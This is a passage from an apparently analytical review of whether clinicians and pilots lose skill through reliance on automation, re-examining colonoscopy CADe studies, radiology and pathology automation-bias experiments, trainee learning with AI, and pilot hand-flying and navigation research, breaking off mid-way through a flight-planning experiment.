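In a separate letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that ADR could understate the problem, because the Polish calculation left out sessile serrated lesions, which can also become cancerous and look quite different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that the loss might indeed be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They also described their study as hypothesis-generating, which is fair and more modest than much of the news coverage,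 and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

### Norway: no clear change after removal

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each endoscopist worked without CADe, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 procedures in each phase. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori, the second author, was also the senior author of the Polish study.

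The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp that looked 5 mm or larger, instead of using the adenoma detection rate (ADR). The Norwegian quality registry records these findings without waiting for a laboratory to examine the tissue.

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists (6) | 304/1,075 (28.3%) | 291/1,088 (26.7%) | 284/1,045 (27.2%) |
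| Less experienced endoscopists (7) | 216/678 (31.9%) | 257/651 (39.5%) | 173/476 (36.3%) |

The less experienced endoscopists found more adenomas while they had the software. Neither group's detection rate after the software was removed differed significantly from its rate before they had it, with odds ratios of 0.93 (0.76–1.12) for the experienced group and 1.03 (0.79–1.34) for the less experienced one.

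These two odds ratios come from univariable mixed models, which allow for some endoscopists consistently finding more polyps than others but don't adjust for the patients' age, sex or reason for the examination. This makes little difference for the experienced group, whose patients were similar before and after. The less experienced group's patients were older after the AI was removed (a median of 61, compared with 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make polyps more likely, so adjustment would probably have lowered the odds ratio of 1.03.

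The less experienced group's odds ratio is close to 1 although its rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. This is partly because three members whose rates had been below the group's average from the start performed only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase. With fewer of their procedures in the total, the average rises even if nobody improves.

### Can both results be right?

The Norwegian data show no significant fall, but they don't rule one out. The experienced group started at a rate of 28.3%, or odds of 0.283/0.717 = 0.395. Multiplying by 0.76, the lower end of the confidence interval for the odds ratio, gives odds of 0.300, or a rate of 0.300/1.300 = 23.1%. The data are therefore consistent with a drop to about 23%, as well as a rise to about 31%.

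The interval for the odds ratio is 0.53 to 0.89 in the Polish study and 0.76 to 1.12 in the Norwegian one. They overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, which would mean a fall of roughly two to five percentage points from a baseline of 28%. A rough test of the difference between the central estimates gives a *p* of about 0.07, so the studies don't clearly contradict each other. Both are compatible with a modest loss, although the Norwegian result is also compatible with no loss.

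The study by Pedersen and colleagues had less power to detect a loss than its total of 5,013 procedures suggests. They planned for 688 procedures per phase in each group, to detect a change in the adenoma detection rate from 30% to 35%. The usual formula for comparing two percentages requires about twice as many. The experienced group exceeded the planned number, with over 1,000 procedures per phase, but the less experienced group fell short after the AI was removed.

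The two studies also measured unaided performance at different times. In Poland, endoscopists worked unaided on days that fell within weeks of work with the software. The Norwegian study averaged results over the whole period after the software was permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear after removal. If an endoscopist searched poorly in her first ten unaided procedures and then recovered, her average over 100 would barely change.

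The Polish centres were still using the AI software when the decline occurred, and all 19 endoscopists were highly experienced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in *Endoscopy*, instead says the decline came after the software was withdrawn, especially among less experienced endoscopists. Even the reply by Budzyń and his co-authors refers to a lower adenoma detection rate "once AI was withdrawn".

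The timing of the Polish study is more relevant to a hospital that worries about outages, because when software fails for a day, its users go straight from aided to unaided work without months to readjust. The Norwegian study's timing is more relevant to whether people recover if a hospital stops using the software altogether.

There are two other possible reasons for the different results. First, the experienced Norwegian endoscopists may have paid little attention to CADe, which would have given them little opportunity to become dependent on it. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. Second, the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm. If endoscopists became worse at finding only the smallest adenomas, ADR would fall in Poland but the Norwegian measure would not change. The number of advanced adenomas would stay the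 same, as it did in Poland.

### Three years in Yokohama

The Japanese evidence makes it harder to explain everything by timing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a single hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of its examination rooms had CADe, so its endoscopists switched between aided and unaided work much as the Polish ones did. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from rooms with CADe to 2,356 similar patients from rooms without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

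They found no decline in unaided detection over the three years. Endoscopists whose ADR was at least 25% before the software arrived maintained a higher rate in unaided procedures, and those who started below 25% showed no significant change. In a conference abstract on the same data, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) report an overall ADR of 40.5% with CADe and 32.4% without it.

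The researchers tracked performance over time with a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up successes and failures in order and compares the running total with a chosen standard. They examined it in blocks of 50 colonoscopies. CUSUM is good at showing when someone drifts below the standard, but it is less suited to showing whether a strong endoscopist is as good as she would have been without the software, because she can lose some skill and still be well above the standard.

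As Pedersen and colleagues point out, endoscopists may also have improved through ordinary experience over the three years, which could hide a negative λ. The hospital had no comparison group working without the software. The editorial in *Endoscopy* treats the study as robust evidence against deskilling but notes that it covered one centre and that developers of the CADe system were among its authors. The study is evidence against a large loss that appears within months wherever endoscopists mix aided and unaided work, but it does not prove that the software is safe.

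A dispute about these data concerns possible harm during aided work rather than loss of unaided skill. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese endoscopists had found more high-grade adenomas and invasive cancers in the group without CADe. They suggested that the software draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. This calls into question whether ADR is still a good measure of an endoscopist's work once software helps to raise it.

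In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers confirmed the difference and gave the counts:

| Finding | With CADe | Without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas | 72 (3.0%) | 79 (4.6%) |
| Invasive cancers | 16 (0.7%) | 31 (1.8%) |

The percentages fit if they are shares of all the growths found. They can't be shares of patients, since 79 out of 2,356 is 3.4%, not 4.6%. CADe adds many small growths, which lowers the percentage that are dangerous even if endoscopists find just as many dangerous ones. The difference in high-grade adenomas almost vanishes when they are counted per patient. The difference in cancers remains, at 31 against 16, but a rough test on the counts gives a *p* of about 0.04, which is weaker evidence than the published 0.001.

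The researchers also note that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across. They think an endoscopist is unlikely to overlook something so large just because a box has appeared elsewhere on the screen, and that unmeasured differences between the patients are a better explanation. In a newer randomised trial of 1,373 patients, reported in an abstract in *Late-breaking trials in IBD*, endoscopists found advanced adenomas in 5.5% of patients with CADe and 7.6% without it. The difference is in the direction that Henry and East feared, but the odds ratio was 0.71 (0.46–1.10), so it could easily be due to chance.

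### A trial that could detect a modest loss

Larger trials are under way, but they may not show whether endoscopists lose skill. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT-Positive Colonoscopy* cites ACCEPT as a trial that could show whether better detection leads to fewer cancers and deaths. ACCEPT assigns patients to aided or unaided examinations, but the same endoscopists perform both, so it has no comparison group of endoscopists unexposed to the software. For trainees, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* identifies unaided performance after training as the research priority.

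Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. Half of the endoscopists could start using CADe immediately while the other half waited, and later the groups would swap. If a screening programme closed partway through, the closure would affect both groups, so researchers could subtract its effect. They would also need to test endoscopists without the software, on scattered days during the period of use and again after its removal, to find out whether any loss is temporary.

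Such a trial would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in ADR from 28% to 25%, and more once researchers allowed for differences between endoscopists. The two groups in the Polish study had 795 and 648. If researchers also recorded withdrawal times, they could check whether endoscopists who found fewer adenomas had spent less time looking.

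## Do other clinicians lose skill, and do trainees fail to gain it?

Outside colonoscopy, there is almost no direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill by working with AI. Researchers have run many experiments on AI aids in radiology, pathology and other fields, but most compare people with and without the aid over the same short period, so they can reveal a benefit or automation bias but not deskilling. The evidence on trainees is slightly better. In a few small studies, people who had trained with AI later did at least as well as people who had trained without it.

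### Errors while the aid is on

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had in fact simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

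| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the problem in a real clinic, where programs are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. They also measure automation bias rather than deskilling, because the radiologists had only just started using the system.

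Sánchez also describes a smaller experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They had the ability to find many of these cancers, because they did so when they worked alone.

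Other reader studies measure the benefit of an aid. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education*, asked three junior radiologists to look for cleft lip and palate in ultrasound images of 3,168 fetuses. The radiologists first worked alone and then, after a two-week break, with a program that marked the relevant structures and suggested a diagnosis. The sensitivity of their majority verdict rose from 89.9% to 96.1%, and the average time per case fell by more than half, from 11.9 to 5.3 seconds. A hospital would count the saved time as a benefit, but it also means the radiologists spent less time examining each case, and a comparison over a few weeks can't show whether that would matter after a year.

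The trials of language models that Sánchez describes also measured how doctors perform with a model at hand, not their unaided skill afterwards. In one, by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. In another, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy could consult a model on six cases. Those whose model gave deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others.

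### What the reviews counted as deskilling

Review articles can make the evidence look stronger than it is. For their systematic review, Natali and colleagues searched three databases and found 60 records, 31 of them duplicates. After screening these and following up citations, they included 22 papers. Six were interview or attitude studies, and the other sixteen were reviews, conceptual analyses, an essay and opinion pieces. They drew 17 concerns about deskilling from these papers, including the loss of physical examination skills, which six papers raise. The worry is common, but none of the 22 papers was itself an experiment on clinicians' skill.

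Heudel, Crochet and Filori, in *AI in medicine* (2026), looked for quantitative evidence published up to August 2025 and concluded that evidence of deskilling is scarce but "consistent across specialties". Their abstract gives four examples, from colonoscopy, radiology, pathology and cytology (the study of cells under a microscope).

Their colonoscopy example is the Polish study, which they wrongly call a randomised trial. They also say the adenoma detection rate "remained stable" with AI, although it was lower than before the software was introduced.

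The radiology example appears to be the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which also involved 27 radiologists. Heudel and colleagues report that wrong suggestions increased false-positive recalls, in which a clinic calls back a healthy woman for more tests, by up to 12%. This is hard to reconcile with the drops of 37 to 60 percentage points in Sánchez's account. In both accounts, the radiologists could see the suggestions when they made the errors.

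In the pathology example, more than 30% of participants abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing a wrong AI suggestion under time pressure. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) seems to outline this experiment, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) appears to report it in more detail. Participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and correct advice led them to correct a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't make the reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

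The figures of 7% and 30% are compatible because many participants could each have abandoned one or two correct judgements. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so participants gave in to more than 7% of the wrong advice. But they made all these errors with the AI's advice on the screen, so this too is automation bias.

The cytology example comes from a change in cervical screening that didn't involve AI. When the UK began testing samples for human papillomavirus first, the number that needed examination under a microscope fell by 80–85%, and the number of laboratories fell from 45 to 8. Trainees in this field probably have fewer chances to learn, and AI could have a similar effect if it took over most of the cases, but the fall in cases doesn't measure anyone's skill.

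Of the four examples, then, only the Polish study compared clinicians' unaided work before and after a period with AI.

Sánchez distinguished automation bias from skill retention more carefully. The review covers studies of image-reading software and language models, with searches of four databases last updated on 20 August 2026. Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, again the Polish one, and classed that evidence as an early signal rather than a demonstrated effect.

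The review may have missed some evidence, because Sánchez selected the studies alone, did not aim to include every relevant one, and excluded preprints. Its discussion of skill retention leaves out the Japanese study, in which experienced endoscopists showed no decline, but including that study would not have added evidence about other specialties. Sánchez warns against treating weak evidence of harm as evidence of safety, since researchers usually design trials to detect benefits.

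### The argument about never-skilling

Trainees might be more vulnerable than experts because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. Some clinicians interviewed about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* feared that juniors who grew up with AI would lack certain skills, but their opinion is not evidence that juniors do lack them.

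Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, argue that never-skilling, where trainees fail to gain a skill, is a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling. But they are optimistic about current tools. Clinicians must still review each suggestion and then confirm or override it, and the authors think they learn a little from every case by doing so.

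Oettl and colleagues' main example of upskilling is a study of radiology residents who scored lung disease on chest X-rays. Residents who used an AI tool made fewer errors, and their scores agreed with one another 22% better. But they were measured while using the tool, so the study doesn't show that they learned anything. Even without learning, their scores would agree more if they all saw the same suggestions and tended to follow them. Heudel and colleagues make a similar inference when they treat worse performance with an AI aid as evidence of deskilling.

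Oettl and colleagues also claim that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only once AI fully automates a task. This seems wrong because, as Macnamara and colleagues argued, people can keep doing a task but stop practising parts of it.

They compare AI with calculators, which they say freed mathematicians to work on harder problems. The comparison is less reassuring because diagnostic programs are less reliable than calculators, and a radiologist has to notice when the program has missed a fracture.

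The disagreement is therefore largely about whether trainees learn enough from confirming or overriding the AI's answers to produce answers themselves. To settle it, researchers have to test trainees without the AI.

### Endoscopists who trained with CADe

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six endoscopists in Poland, three who had trained with computer-aided detection (CADe) and three who had trained without it. All six had to perform at least 500 supervised colonoscopies to finish training. The researchers examined the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each endoscopist performed after qualifying.

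| Later unaided colonoscopies | Trained with CADe (3,000) | Trained without CADe (3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma (ADR) | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| At least one sessile lesion | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| At least one advanced adenoma | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Median withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

Trainees who trained with CADe found more adenomas afterwards than those who trained without it, which is evidence against CADe having stopped them from learning to search. They also took about a minute longer to inspect the bowel. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the frequent alerts had taught them to look closely. Careless searching, by contrast, might explain the decline among experienced endoscopists in the other Polish study. But withdrawal times were missing for 38% of the procedures, so the difference in inspection time is uncertain.

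The difference in ADR is also much less certain than one would expect from 6,000 colonoscopies, because only six people performed them. Orzeszko and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, but it treats the colonoscopies as independent. They cite earlier work in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%. If endoscopists' true rates typically differ from the average by 5 points, which is modest compared with that range, two groups of three would differ by 5 points or more about a fifth of the time even if the training made no difference. The study was also retrospective, and the trainees were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of training.

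An average over 1,000 colonoscopies could also hide poor early performance, because an endoscopist who struggled through her first 50 unaided examinations would have had another 950 to catch up. The researchers excluded any later procedures with CADe, which suggests that some of the six may have kept using the software between their unaided examinations.

The results are still evidence against severe never-skilling from CADe. But the trainees had a supervisor, and CADe is only a cueing aid, so the results may not carry over to programs that name the diagnosis.

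### Training with AI and testing without it

Zhang and colleagues ran a randomised pilot study with 12 junior radiologists who had one to three years' experience and 12 trainees who had less than a year. After a lecture on clefts, the participants completed four rounds of training. In each round they studied 20 cases and then took a 300-case exam without AI. Both the AI group and the comparison group saw the correct diagnoses for the training cases. The AI group also saw the type of view in each image, boxes around the anatomical structures and the program's suggested diagnosis.

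Of the 300 exam cases, 200 were the same every time and 100 were new.

| Unaided exam results | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced: sensitivity on repeated cases, lowest to highest exam | 67.6–71.8% | 55.2–63.3% |
| Less experienced: average accuracy on new cases | 90.9% | 89.5% (*p* = 0.23) |
| More experienced: sensitivity on repeated cases, lowest to highest exam | 85.9–90.3% | 77.5–83.5% |
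| More experienced: average accuracy on new cases | 97.1% | 95.8% (*p* = 0.01) |

(The results and methods sections of the paper label the groups differently. The table assumes that the higher-scoring groups were the junior radiologists, as the results section implies.)

The people who trained with AI did better unaided, but their lead on new cases was little more than one percentage point. New cases matter most because they show whether people can apply what they have learned. The lead was larger on repeated cases, but it was already there in the first exam, after only 20 training cases. Each group had only six people, so some of those who trained with AI may have been better at the task from the start.

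Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, review several other training studies. In one, by Lyu and colleagues, 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images alone, with computer-aided diagnosis or from an expert. Average scores out of 100 were 38 for self-study, 52 with the computer and 54 with the expert. Li and colleagues conclude that an AI training aid can come close to expert teaching. But if there were four residents in each group, a rough calculation suggests that studying with the computer could be anywhere from 13 points worse than expert teaching to 9 points better, though its advantage over studying alone is more convincing.

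In a larger trial by Chen and colleagues, residents at several hospitals learned to diagnose thyroid nodules over 18 months. Both AI-assisted training and specialty training led to more accurate diagnoses than conventional training. Li and colleagues, who describe both trials, don't say whether the residents had AI help during the tests. If they did, the scores would not measure how much they had learned.

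### When AI teaches and when it does the trainee's work

None of these randomised studies tests the situation that worries Oettl and colleagues, in which AI does part of the work that would have taught the trainee. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI added an explanation to cases that both groups studied, so neither group lost practice. Over four rounds, participants in the AI group each studied 80 cases with the program and read 1,200 exam cases without it, whereas a trainee in a hospital where a program answers every case might never read an image alone.

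Trainees learn from cases, so the number they handle matters. Natali and colleagues cite an interviewee who argued that expertise depends more on the number and difficulty of the cases a clinician handles than on years of experience. They also cite a pathology paper by Nakagawa and colleagues, which warns that if AI handles all the simple cases, future pathologists may not become competent at most of the lesions they would otherwise see. Both claims are arguments rather than measurements, but they describe a more serious threat than an extra box on a training image.

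Trainees in ordinary work may also get less feedback than Zhang and colleagues' participants, who saw the correct diagnosis for every training case, so a mistake by the program need not have misled them. A trainee at work may never find out that she and the program both missed a fracture, and she could learn the program's error as correct. Sánchez cites a study in which experts checked GPT-4's summaries of how 184 diseases typically present. They judged 56% good enough for teaching, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate. A student who relied on these summaries without a teacher would have trouble telling which were deficient.

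What the AI shows also matters. A box around a cleft in the upper lip shows the trainee what to look for in the next fetus, whereas the word "cleft" alone gives her only the answer to the current case. She is likely to learn more if she has to make her own diagnosis before seeing either, because of the generation effect, although none of these studies isolated the effect of diagnosing first.

A direct test of never-skilling would randomly assign new radiology residents to read ordinary cases for a year with or without a program that shows its answer first. All of them would then read the same new images without the program. If their scores varied about as much as those in the breast ultrasound trial, 20 to 25 residents in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points out of 100.

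## What has cockpit automation done to pilots' skills?

Airline pilots who have worked with autopilots for years can mostly still fly by hand, though less precisely if they have had little recent practice. They have more trouble with mental work that computers have taken over, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is. Most studies compare pilots who differ in other ways too, so they can't show how much of these problems is due to automation. The clearest causal evidence comes from a randomised experiment on flight planning, but its participants were students who had never planned a flight.

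### What the computers do

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes the main systems in a modern airliner. The autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director calculates and displays the control movements needed to keep the aircraft on its route, so a pilot who switches off the autopilot may still only be following instructions. The flight management computer handles navigation. Pilots enter the route in advance as a list of waypoints with altitudes and speeds, and the computer calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each waypoint in turn. Another system monitors for failures, identifies them and often recommends what to do.

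Pilots program and supervise these systems. For example, when the computer picks where to start the descent, the crew is supposed to check it with its own rough calculation. Many airlines also let pilots turn the systems off now and then for practice.

An autopilot acts without waiting for the pilot to accept each action, so it isn't a recommending aid. The flight director is closer, since it shows commands that the pilot then carries out. Casner and colleagues think that following these commands probably isn't enough to keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp.

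### Flying by hand

Regulators have worried about automation's effect on pilots' skills for more than twenty years. In a preliminary report on incidents from 2002 and 2003, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority warned that crews of highly automated aircraft might lose their manual flying skills and respond badly to failures.

*The influence of training level* (Friedrich, 2021) describes a 1995 experiment in which Veillette compared pilots of more and less automated aircraft. The two groups' manual control differed significantly, especially in abnormal operations, and the pilots used to automation strayed further from the ideal path. But airlines don't assign pilots to aircraft at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

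Later researchers looked at how much pilots had recently flown by hand. Ebbatson gave pilots of highly automated aircraft a demanding manual task, and an examiner rated a significant proportion of them poor. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues explain in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* that hand-flying in the few weeks before the test correlated more strongly with performance than a pilot's total career hours did. However, pilots who are good at hand-flying may choose to do more of it.

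Haslbeck and colleagues then compared two groups expected to differ as much as possible in how much practice they had: long-haul captains and short-haul first officers. Confident pilots are more likely to volunteer for such tests, but the airline's scheduling department sent almost all of these pilots as part of their normal duties. Each pilot flew a 45-minute approach to Munich in a simulator. Partway through, the researchers disabled the autopilot, and the pilot had to follow the runway's radio guidance beams by hand, without the flight director. Licensing rules allow a deviation of at most one "dot" on the cockpit display.

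| | Long-haul captains (27) | Short-haul first officers (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average career flight hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Landings flown in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Pilots who exceeded the limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The captains' typical error was more than twice the first officers', both sideways and vertically, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in how many exceeded the limits is less certain (*p* of about 0.07 on a rough test).

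The table also shows several differences between the groups that make it hard to say why the captains did worse. The captains were 20 years older and had left flight school long before. They flew a simulated Airbus A340, which is over four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. Their last two simulator sessions had dealt more with executive decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying.

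Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, could separate some of these explanations because they compared captains with other captains. They tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four equal groups, made up of captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet type was the best predictor of precision, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or time since flight school. Age and rank therefore don't seem to be the main reason.

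The subtitle of Haslbeck and colleagues' paper says that automation erodes flying skills, but their comparison is mostly about how many flights pilots make. The short-haul A320 has an autopilot too, and they chose to compare it with the long-haul A340 partly because the two cockpits are so similar. If an airline removed the autopilots from both fleets, its long-haul pilots would still make far fewer landings than its short-haul pilots. Automation could add to the problem, since a pilot who makes three landings a month has little practice to lose, but neither study measured how much it adds.

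Pilots may also not realise how much skill they have lost. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Gillen in which pilots rated their skills more highly than their simulator performance justified, and performed below certification standards. This fits Macnamara and colleagues' argument that people who work with automation overestimate their unaided skill. But people often overestimate themselves, and without a comparison group, Gillen's result doesn't show that automation made the pilots more overconfident.

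### Keeping track of the flight

Casner and colleagues tested mental skills as well as hand-flying. They had 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, fly in a simulator with different systems switched on and off. A copilot carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with neither autopilot nor flight director, yet the pilots missed just one of 48 course assignments when they flew the arrival that way. They missed more of the speed and altitude assignments (7 and 5 of 48), but some were also missed with the autopilot on (4 and 1).

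Navigating without the flight management computer was harder. All 16 had learned during their initial training to navigate with VORs, radio beacons on the ground, but none of them still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and fifteen managed to fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. They had trouble with keeping track of the flight and working out what came next:

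| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error. In an interview with Inside Science, Casner described keeping an up-to-date mental picture of the aircraft's position as "flat-out intellectual work".

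The researchers also introduced three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified them.

| Failure | Noticed something wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| All airspeed readings were false | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

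Almost all the pilots noticed that a reading was wrong, but some then failed to work out what the aircraft was doing. This resembles the distinction between evaluative and generative skill. Twelve pilots followed the lagging altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

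Casner and colleagues conclude that hand-flying skills last well once learned, while mental skills need regular practice. They compare this with a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues found the same pattern after training pilots and then keeping them from flying for four months. Casner and colleagues' own data don't fully fit this division. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, the pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments after abandoning the approach, a higher error rate than in several of the navigation tasks. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so we can't judge directly from the error rates which skill declined more.

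More importantly, nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, and the study had no comparison group that had flown without automation. Some of them may never have been good at the tasks they failed. The pilots no longer practised beacon navigation, so the study gives a reasonable idea of what happens when an airline switches off a computer its pilots rely on, but it can't show how much their skills had declined.

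### Does following along count as practice?

The report by Casner and colleagues is also relevant to whether checking an aid's work helps preserve a skill. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or about something else. The pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the flight management computer on, compared with 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76).

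Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may lose their skills unless they closely follow what the computer is doing. If so, radiologists and analysts could protect their skills by paying proper attention to an aid's output. But the correlation behind this suggestion may arise because pilots who concentrate well fly better, whether or not they have spent years monitoring the computer attentively. With only 16 pilots, the correlation of 0.56 is also compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 0.8. An experiment to test whether attentive monitoring preserves skills would have to assign some pilots to follow the computer actively and then test them unaided months later.

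Ordinary training isn't necessarily a substitute. Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the three failures no better than the other pilots did. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines have pilots rehearse a few familiar failures, and that this doesn't prepare them for unfamiliar ones.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a newer study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examined which mental skills fade by testing 24 airline-type pilots on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had last flown an Airbus A320 or Boeing 737 between 6 and 12 months earlier, and eight between 12 and 24 months earlier. Collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed more likely to fade than predicting, planning and communicating. Pilots also seemed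 to forget how the automatic systems work and interact, so the skill of using automation well can fade too.

The groups differed in how long ago they had last flown one of these aircraft, not in how much they had relied on automation, so the study provides little evidence about people who keep working with an aid. It also had only four pilots per group for each aircraft type, and its conclusions rest largely on what the pilots said as they worked. Some problems were unrelated to time away. Half of the participants had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, with no difference among the three groups.

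### Two accidents

Haslbeck and colleagues cite two crashes, Air France 447 and Asiana 214, as signs of poor manual skill. The official investigations found serious problems with how the crews flew, but neither established that automation had eroded a skill the pilots once had.

In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. All 228 people on board died. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew's inputs had destabilised the aircraft and that they never recognised the stall. It also found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. They therefore seem more likely never to have learned these skills than to have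 lost them.

Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, came in too low and too slowly at San Francisco in July 2013 and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three passengers died. The pilot flying had unintentionally deactivated the automatic airspeed control. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, failing to monitor the airspeed and abandoning the approach too late. It also criticised the airline for not encouraging hand-flying in normal operations, and thought that more hand-flying might have helped the pilot notice the falling speed and add power.

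The NTSB therefore came closer to blaming a lack of practice. But the pilot was still training on the 777 and had misunderstood its automation, and even a pilot with excellent manual skills can do that. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a similar problem in an earlier accident, in which a China Airlines first officer flying an A300 by hand accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew later engaged the autopilot and didn't realise it was setting the tail to push the nose up.

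Accidents are also a poor guide to the overall effect of automation, because nobody investigates the crashes it prevented. Accidents show what can happen when a crew has to take over, but not how often automation is the reason the crew can't cope.

### Planning a flight with a computer

The evidence most relevant to recommending aids comes from flight planning, where a computer supplies answers and a person uses them. Volz, Yang and colleagues first reported a flight-planning experiment in *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation*, and Volz's 2018 thesis, *Cognitive skill degradation*, gives fuller results.

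The participants were undergraduates with no experience of flight planning. They learned to use an E6-B, a circular slide rule for working out headings, speeds, distances and fuel, and had to get every question right on a practice test. Volz then randomly assigned them to three groups. One always used the slide rule, another used it only in the first and last sessions and used a tablet version in between, and the third alternated between the two. Over the next nine weeks they came in five times, two weeks apart, and answered six questions each time. Of the 59 who started, 46 finished.

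| Share of answers correct | Session 1 (slide rule) | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 (slide rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slide rule (18) | 70% | 53% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| Alternating (12) | 83% | 90% (tablet) | 45% | 95% (tablet) | 47% |
| Tablet in between (16) | 77% | 95% (tablet) | 97% (tablet) | 97% (tablet) | 37% |

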